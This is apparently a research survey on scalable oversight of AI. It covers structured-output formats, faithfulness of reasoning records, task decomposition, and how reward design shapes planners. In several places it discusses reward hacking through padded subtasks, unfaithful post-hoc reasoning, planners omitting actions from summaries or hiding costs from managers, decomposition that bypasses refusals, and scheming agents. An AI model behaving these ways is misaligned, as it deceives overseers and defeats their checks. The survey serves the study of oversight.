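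Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model tested, scored 96.2% on 133 AIME problems with free reasoning and 91.0% in JSON. The seven-problem difference could be chance (p = 0.092), as could the model's four-point drop on graduate-level science questions. Combining the two tests gives a significant result (p = 0.024), but Fan chose that combination after seeing the data, and the effect is no longer significant when a third benchmark is added.

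None of these studies tested newer, stronger models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If the explanation based on capacity is right, a restricted format will still make such models less accurate on tasks near their own limits, where an overseer most needs help. Splitting a task might then reduce the loss of accuracy for whoever does the subtasks, because each one is easier, but leave most of it with the planner.

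### Studies that found no harm

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, argue that earlier comparisons often changed the prompt along with the format. They gave GPT-4o eight kinds of task and required a reasoning part and an answer part in every format, including plain text. They also varied the wording of the system prompt. They found that the format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

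The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each tested at two significance thresholds. At the stricter threshold (p < 0.05), format had an effect in two of the 24. JSON lowered accuracy at tracking shuffled objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, while YAML, another notation for named fields, raised accuracy at joining last letters from 94.0% to 97.7%. Chance would produce about one such result in 24. So there is no sign that a two-field format harms GPT-4o on these tasks, but Fan's long schema lowered the same model's score on hard mathematics by 12 points.

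Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that blocking tokens should help. They consider a model that has finished reasoning and is about to write its answer. Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning and Y* the correct answer, and suppose the format permits Y*. Every token of Y* is then permitted, so constrained decoding divides its probability by Zₜ at each step:

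P_C(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

No Zₜ is greater than 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall. It rises if the program blocks a token that the model might otherwise have chosen at any step in writing Y*. In the example with the number of doses, the probability of the correct answer rose from 30% to 60%.

The proof requires the same prompt and the same reasoning with and without constrained decoding, and a format that allows the correct answer. It gives no guarantee when the format also constrains the reasoning, because the program may then block a good line of thought. The experiments were consistent with this. For ten open models with up to 27 billion parameters, constrained decoding nearly always matched or beat free writing with the same prompt, but reasoning inside JSON could be much worse than reasoning in prose. When the task was to join the last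 letters of four names, Qwen3-1.7B scored 9.8% with its reasoning in a JSON field and 65.2% when only its final answer was constrained. For Qwen3.5-27B, the scores were 93.3% and 95.7%.

Some of the measured gains come from strict marking. Gemma 2 9B scored 86.7% on grade-school mathematics with constrained decoding but 0% without it, because a program could read almost none of its unconstrained JSON replies. Nguyen and colleagues counted valid JSON as a failure if the model had wrapped it in the marks that usually surround code. The more interesting gains came from rules about the content of an answer, such as requiring exactly four letters. One model correctly found the letters a, a, d and y but wrote "aaday" until the four-letter rule made it write "aady". This rule raised Llama 3 8B's score from 53.6% to 71.0%.

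### Wrong answers that fit the format

A proof about the probability of the right answer leaves out something that matters to an overseer, namely what happens to the wrong ones. Suppose a field about a patient's allergies permits only "no allergy" and "not recorded", and the right answer is "no allergy". Left to itself, the model would write:

| Answer | Free writing | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
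| "no allergy" (right) | 20% | 20% |
| "not recorded" (wrong) | 1% | 80% |
| "not sure" (not permitted) | 79% | 0% |

The program checks only the next token. It permits "not" because "not recorded" begins that way, then blocks "sure", so the model has to finish with "not recorded", an answer it had rated very unlikely. Lee and colleagues describe this as a known flaw of the method. Methods that look further ahead are designed to keep the permitted answers in their original proportions, which would produce "no allergy" about 95% of the time, but they can only approximate those proportions and they take more computation.

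Accuracy is 20% in both columns, so a benchmark would show no difference. But the difference is large for the overseer, because a malformed "not sure" is easy to reject, while "not recorded" looks like any other entry. Constrained decoding can therefore make the overseer's job harder even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. The simplest protection is to include "not sure" among the permitted answers.

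### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Researchers who disagree about the size of the format tax mostly agree on the remedy of letting the model reason freely and then putting the result into the format. CRANE does this within a single reply. VeryTrace also works this way, as does Kim and Lee's translator, which is meant to avoid the legibility tax.

Lee and colleagues had open models answer in prose and then rewrite the answer in the required format. Compared with answering and formatting in one step, this significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and lowered it in two. Letting a model reason in a hidden scratchpad first helped in 43 combinations but hurt in 11. The two-step method roughly doubles the number of tokens.

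Fan used one prompt with two phases, "think" and "format". The averages from this experiment were:

| Model | Free reasoning | Format during reasoning | Format afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

This overstates the effect of the order alone, because the schema in the two-phase prompt was also much shorter. Haiku scored 86.0% when it reasoned inside a similarly short schema, so the shorter schema may account for its whole improvement. GPT-4o-mini scored only 47.1% that way, which suggests the order did help it.

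Agents need particular care because they usually act by sending structured requests to tools. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its solution as a tool call, the model wrote no free-form reasoning first, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. Allowing it to write text before calling the tool brought its accuracy back to 59%.

### Records written after the thinking

When a model works inside a format, each field it fills in can influence its answer. If it answers first and formats afterwards, the overseer reads a record that was written too late to have influenced that answer.

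According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a written explanation is faithful only if its steps made a difference to the conclusion, it identifies every important factor, and it correctly describes how those factors led to the output. A record written afterwards can't meet the first condition itself. At best, it accurately describes earlier reasoning that does. The overseer therefore depends on the record matching the free reasoning and on the free reasoning having produced the answer.

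Either can fail. Models sometimes miscopy their own results, as with "aaday". *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines a larger version of this problem in open reasoning models, whose answers can diverge from what they write while thinking. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes two ways the reasoning itself can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer first and then write steps to justify it, or it may write steps that look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer.

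*Project Ariadne* (2026) tested whether an agent's answers depend on its reasoning by changing the reasoning. In one case, the experiment forced an agent to accept a premise that denied human-caused climate change, but its final answer was nearly identical to the original, with a similarity score of 0.97. The paper concludes that the written steps were a justification after the fact. Another possible reading is that the agent sensibly ignored a false premise, as most users would want. Either way, the steps would have misled an overseer who read them to learn why the agent gave its answer. Longer reasoning did not help. On general-knowledge questions, answers with longer reasoning traces tended to change less when the premise changed.

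This evidence comes from free reasoning, and it fits the earlier finding that many of Kimi-K2.6's steps were decorative. If a model writes a separate record of its reasoning, there is another chance for the two to differ. These results show that unfaithful records occur, but not how often they would occur in a format designed for oversight. One could measure this by changing a step in the free reasoning before the model writes its record, then checking whether the model records the changed step or restores the original without saying so.

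As with decorative steps, unfaithfulness matters less to an overseer who can check every line herself. She can also have a program compute the vaccine order from the declared inputs and operations, ignoring the model's own answer, so that the checked steps determine what the clinic buys. But she still would not know why the planner chose a wastage rate of 5%, and a planner could deliberately enlarge the order by entering a higher rate.

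## Whether checked pieces make a sound whole

An overseer who checks every line of every subtask still has to decide whether to accept the combined result. Mai and colleagues designed their proposal for tasks whose complete solutions people can't judge, so it relies on approval of the pieces as evidence about the whole.

### The training loop

The proposal uses a planner, a human-level model and a rule-based verifier. People first train the human-level model on tasks they can judge, so that it reflects their current values. The planner then practises on harder tasks:

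1. The planner splits a task into subtasks.
2. The human-level model solves each subtask and scores its own solution.
3. The planner combines the solutions into a complete one.
4. The verifier scores the complete solution for correctness.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the planner.

If R is the verifier's score and rᵢ is the human-level model's score for subtask i, the planner's reward is

R + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

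The whole procedure repeats because people's values change. Only the human-level model is retrained, and its new judgments reach the planner through the subtask scores.

The verifier tests whether a solution is correct, and the subtask scores should show whether each piece fits human values, but nobody judges whether the complete solution does. The proposal also assumes that a well-aligned human-level model and a suitable verifier already exist, though it is hard to imagine a verifier that could score a transit plan.

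### Booking a dinner

Mai and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. The agent has three subtasks: ask a guest for preferences, find a restaurant that suits everyone, and book a table. A sensible way to combine them is:

```
for each guest:
    ask for the guest's preferred restaurants
find a restaurant that suits everyone
book a table there
```

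The same subtasks can also go together like this:

```
for each guest:
    ask for the guest's preferred restaurants
    for each restaurant the guest names:
        book a table there
find a restaurant that suits everyone
```

If four guests name three restaurants each, the second plan makes 12 bookings. If all four name the same restaurant, four of those bookings are at that restaurant. The agent asks politely, compares the lists and books tables competently, so a judge who saw only the subtasks would have no reason to object.

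The training loop might not detect the problem either. Suppose the verifier checks that the group has a table at a restaurant everyone likes. Both plans pass, and the human-level model gives them the same three subtask scores because their subtasks are identical. The plans therefore earn the same reward, however those scores are added or weighted. A verifier that counted bookings would catch the problem, but somebody would have to think of that rule beforehand.

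### Part-to-complete generalization

Mai and colleagues hope that the planner will prefer the sensible plan anyway. Their part-to-complete generalization hypothesis is that a planner trained with feedback on the values shown in the pieces will learn to combine the pieces in ways that also fit those values. They compare this to weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's flawed labels may learn the intended task instead of copying the flaws. A planner that had learned why people dislike wasteful bookings might avoid them without being penalized for them specifically.

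Mai and colleagues expect the hypothesis to hold to some extent, and say that researchers need to measure how well it holds for different tasks and models. One test would use tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. Non-experts would give feedback on the pieces during training, and experts would then judge the complete solutions. Even a good result would not show what the planner is aiming for, and they acknowledge that their method does not directly address a model's internal objectives.

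### Restricting how the pieces combine

They suggest three ways to make the hypothesis more likely to hold. One is to allow only simple structures, such as sequences or trees. They point out that banning loops inside other loops would have ruled out the bad plan in the dinner example.

It would not have ruled out every bad plan. A planner could use a single loop to ask each guest for a favourite restaurant and book it immediately, still producing four bookings. A rule against booking inside a loop would prevent both plans, but it would also stop an agent from booking separate dinners for five offices. A contract for the booking subtask could instead require that the group has already agreed on the restaurant.

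Trees have their own drawback, since each result goes to only one later subtask. In the network example from the beginning, the findings about the servers matter both to the final report and to the question of how attacks might interact. A planner limited to trees would have to repeat the work on the servers or pass its findings through the subtask on interactions.

Some failures can occur even when subtasks follow the simplest structure. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an agent asked to summarize customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent searches the customer records and eventually sends an email. Both actions are reasonable on their own, but the email contains raw customer data. A system that checked each action separately would probably approve them all. If the format required every step to declare its inputs, the overseer could at least see that the email drew on the customer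 records as well as the summary.

In an example from Christiano, an AI system generates just two questions. The first is "What does the user want?" and the second is which behaviour is best according to those values. Both sound harmless, but the second starts a search for whatever scores highest on a description of the user's wishes. If that description includes never letting a clinic run out of vaccine, the best-scoring behaviour might include hiding the cost from a manager who would reduce the order, although nobody approved that and it appears in neither question. Christiano concluded that having sensible people answer sensible questions would not be enough. The system's operators would also have to understand which kinds of search lead to such behaviour, which he considered an open theoretical problem.

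### Subtasks that are too simple

The second suggestion is to make subtasks about as difficult as a person can understand and verify. Simpler subtasks are easier to judge, but they leave more of the logic to the planner when it combines them.

Suppose the dinner subtasks were "send a message", "compare two names" and "press the booking button". The judge could approve all of them with complete confidence, but the planner would still decide whom to message, which names to compare and when to press the button, which is nearly the whole task. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. Even without loops, three subtasks can go in six orders, and ten in about 3.6 million. This is a problem for low-bandwidth oversight, which needs pieces of only a few words.

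Models can fail to combine pieces that they can solve separately. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, had GPT-5.4 write a list of intermediate goals for each of 354 mathematics problems. Six other models tried each goal separately and also tried the whole problem with no help, with the list of goals, and with the list and all the intermediate answers. A model passed a test if at least one of its eight attempts was right. Depending on the model, 33% to 48% of the problems fell into what the researchers call the composition gap, where the model could reach every goal separately but could not solve the whole problem even when given all the intermediate answers. After the researchers removed likely grading errors, the range was 24% to 37%.

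These figures don't show how common the gap is, because the researchers chose problems on which one small model had already shown it. They also didn't test the final step separately, since its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem, so some models may have failed because they found that step too hard. Still, one small model solved both intermediate goals of a problem in all eight attempts, then failed the whole problem in all eight attempts when given both answers. Another model solved the same problem in six of eight attempts with the same help.

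Checked pieces can also help a great deal. In a pilot with ten programming problems, 6.5% of attempts succeeded without help, 41.2% with a list of goals, and 88.8% with verified functions that achieved those goals. Ten problems is a small sample, but a verified function may solve more of the remaining problem than an intermediate answer does in mathematics.

The study measured ability, and a rule-based verifier would catch this kind of failure but not the 12 bookings, where the planner successfully combines the pieces in a way nobody wants.

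### Summaries and checks on the joins

The third suggestion is to show the human-level model a summary of the complete solution. The model may not understand every detail, but it could judge whether the overall plan seems right. Mai and colleagues expect these judgments to be imperfect and hope that the planner will learn the intention behind them.

The value of a summary depends on who writes it. "We asked all four guests, booked a table at a restaurant they like and confirmed that it suits everyone" could describe the plan with 12 bookings. If the planner wrote the summaries and earned rewards for approval, it would have a reason to leave out the other 11 bookings. A program could instead list every action that affects the outside world, such as messages, payments and bookings, and a judge could spot the problem from the entry "tables booked: 12" alone.

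Seeing the whole task can change a model's judgment of it. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused some harmful tasks when it saw the original request but carried them out when another model had split them into subtasks.

An overseer can also check how the pieces fit together. Afoud and Wu propose separate checks for individual results, the assembled results and the final answer. The check on assembled results tests whether each reference points to something, whether the types fit, and whether the parts concern the people or things assumed in the plan. VeryTrace's check of the conclusion has a similar purpose. In the code that Mai and colleagues wrote for the bad dinner plan, each guest's list replaces the previous one, so the search for a shared restaurant uses only the last guest's preferences. A check on the assembled results could catch that mistake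 but not the extra bookings, because they are part of the plan. Afoud and Wu warn that if a plan connects the wrong subtasks, later steps can't repair it.

### What the reward encourages

The reward also has the weakness of adding up the subtask scores, so the planner can gain more from padding its plan than from doing the task. Suppose the verifier gives at most 1 point for each subtask and the judge gives at most 1 point for the result. A plan with three good subtasks and a correct result earns 4 points, while one with ten trivial subtasks and a wrong result earns 10.

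Similar rewards have caused problems in mathematics training. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that training collapsed almost immediately when they summed the scores for individual steps. The possible total grows with the number of steps, and their model learned to write high-scoring steps of preliminary thinking without solving the problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that kept repeating the same criticism, which raised its process score while its outcome score fell.

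Averaging step scores doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate the number of steps. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tried a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the share of steps judged correct, and the model responded by splitting simple operations into needless smaller ones. If three of four steps are correct, the share is 75%, but splitting each correct step into three raises it to 90%. Under another reward, which divided each step's score by the number of steps, the model put its entire solution into one step.

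Cheng and colleagues instead let the worst step determine the value of a solution, so adding easy steps doesn't raise it. Training this way worked about as well as training with rewards for correct answers. A planner scored this way, however, would have fewer chances of a low score if it created fewer subtasks. It might hand over the whole task as a single subtask, which would defeat the purpose of splitting it.

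Padding is not inevitable. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) trains a model to invent long tasks for an agent and rewards it for declaring subtasks. With this reward, the model's action sequences were about as long as without it, and a larger share of the actions contributed to the final task. Mai and colleagues could also limit the number of subtasks or deduct points for each one.

A harder problem to fix is that the same model solves and judges each subtask. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, notes that a model that judges its own work may exploit its own evaluation habits and inflate its scores. In this proposal, the planner could learn to exploit those habits too. If the human-level model tends to overrate its own explanations, the planner will get more reward by asking for explanations than for calculations. Using a different model as the judge would help, though less if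 it had similar training.

Mai and colleagues argue that the design resists this kind of gaming because a bad solution would have to satisfy many independent constraints. But the same model applies all the subtask constraints, so they are hardly independent. And the plan with 12 bookings satisfies all of them.

### No direct test so far

Nobody seems to have published a test of the proposal. Mai's slides *Towards Scalable Alignment of Reasoning Models*, from August 2025 or later, give the next steps as designing a benchmark for part-to-complete generalization and implementing the method. The project page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, lists only the original paper and a talk as outputs.

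*Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) trains a planner and an answer-writing model in separate stages, each with its own reward, but its goal is better research answers, not oversight. *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, by Yan and Lipton, studies a setting in which people can give feedback only on outputs below a certain size.

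In the composition-gap study, Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a small model only on final answers and another on intermediate goals as well. The second copy scored slightly lower on a set of hard competition problems (63.4%, compared with 65.4%). This suggests that rewarding good pieces won't automatically teach a model to combine them. But the two training runs differed in other ways, and neither involved human values, so the result is weak evidence about the hypothesis itself.

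### Forty subtasks

Even if the planner combines the pieces properly, small risks in each can add up. Suppose a task has 40 subtasks, each with a 1% chance of containing an error that the overseer misses. That would be the case if one subtask in ten had an error and the overseer caught nine errors out of ten, which is about the rate at which VeryTrace's verifier caught faulty solutions to grade-school problems. The chance that at least one error gets through depends on how the errors are related:

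| How the errors occur | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Always together | 1% |
| Independently | 33% |
| Never two in the same task | 40% |

The middle figure is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰. The others come from a rule that holds for any events. If pᵢ is the chance of a missed error in subtask i, then

max(pᵢ) ≤ P(at least one error) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

An overseer who knows nothing about how the errors are related can rely only on the upper limit. To keep the total risk below 1%, she would need a risk of at most 0.025% per subtask, or one in 4,000.

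Real tasks may fail more often than the independent case suggests. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that as tasks get longer, an agent's chance of finishing without an error falls faster than a constant error rate would predict, possibly because agents rarely notice and undo early mistakes. The 1% figure may also rise if the planner trains on the overseer's verdicts.

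When every subtask has to be right, total risk is lowest if errors always occur together, as the table shows. Shared errors are harmful, however, when several subtasks are evidence for the same conclusion, because the overseer is relying on them not to be wrong together.

### Judgment and shared assumptions

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute examine a task of this kind in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable agent is safe to release. The final product is an estimate of the probability that the new agent is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The paper gives two reasons why splitting up this task may not make it easy to oversee.

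First, some subtasks will still need judgment. An example is judging how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether the new agent is scheming. This question is short and specific, but experts may disagree about the answer, and no format can settle it. Splitting the task is still useful if people can judge each part better than they could judge the whole. Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often that is true in this field.

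The second reason is that the results are probabilities whose errors are related. They imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that the new agent is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. Anyone who treated the papers as independent would be far too confident.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that before reading the papers, an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming. Each paper will be reassuring if the agent is honest, and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if the agent is scheming. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers would be reassuring either way. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, roughly 100 times higher than with independent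 papers, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would barely change it.

The problem in this example can arise even if no single paper contains a mistake, so an overseer could check all ten and find no fault. Shared theories are only one source of the problem. Agents with the same training may make the same mistakes, and human reviewers may share blind spots. The overseer could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but then she would depend on its choice. Bowkis and colleagues think that existing oversight methods, including debate and iterated amplification, have no satisfactory way to combine such results. The difficulty is much smaller for a proof or a vaccine order, because each piece is either right or wrong and the answer follows from the pieces by fixed rules.

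*Recursive Oversight Decomposition* (2026) proposes that overseers check scientific claims made by highly capable AI by examining how the evidence for each claim breaks down. They would use explicit criteria of "Scientific Completeness" intended to expose hidden assumptions and fragile results. The paper also proposes ensemble decomposition to reduce the bias of any one model. If several models each broke the comparison of two transit designs into parts, for instance, one might include the trade-off between immediate and distant costs that another left out. This would help less if the models had similar training and all omitted the same thing. The paper describes experiments in formal mathematics and biology but reports no results from them.

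### Checks with a known chance of missing an error

For some tasks, an overseer can calculate how much evidence a successful check provides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses the example of a conference schedule. An AI system says the schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer writes a complete list of requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. She then picks requirements at random and checks them against the original records. If there are J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, each check has at least a 1/J chance of finding one, whatever the AI system says.

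The paper also allows for mistakes by the organizer. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a properly performed check, and c the lowest chance that she performs it properly. The highest chance that a false claim passes a check is then

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The organizer starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by q̄ after each check that passes. She rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she is willing to take. The paper proves that her probability of accepting a false claim is at most δ. The proof doesn't require the checks to be independent, and it holds even if the AI system adapts its answers to her earlier questions.

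Take δ = 5%, so that the score has to reach 20. If there are 40 requirements and only one is broken, a perfect organizer needs 119 successful checks, because random selection often repeats a requirement. She would do better to go through the list once. Random checks save work when any false claim must fail many of them. If a false claim would fail at least a quarter of the possible checks, the numbers are:

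| Chance that the overseer makes a mistake on a check | Successful checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 100% |
| 1% | 11 | 90% |
| 10% | 12 | 28% |

The last column is for the case where the AI system always gives an adequate answer. Its values fall quickly because, as in Ought's experiment, one failed check is enough to reject a true claim.

For some tasks, a random check has a good chance of catching any error. To check that two large tables of numbers, A and B, multiply to give C, an overseer can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong anywhere, the comparison reveals it at least half the time, so five comparisons, each with a new random column, reduce the risk of accepting a wrong table to at most about 3%. The comparisons test the complete product,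 so it doesn't matter how the model divided up the work.

The guarantee depends on a list or test that the AI system did not choose and that covers the whole claim. If a planner chooses the subtasks, the overseer can't be sure they cover the whole claim, since the planner may have left one out. The overseer also needs a value for q. She can calculate it for a schedule or a table of numbers, but nobody knows the chance that a misleading answer about whether an experiment is relevant will pass an expert's review.
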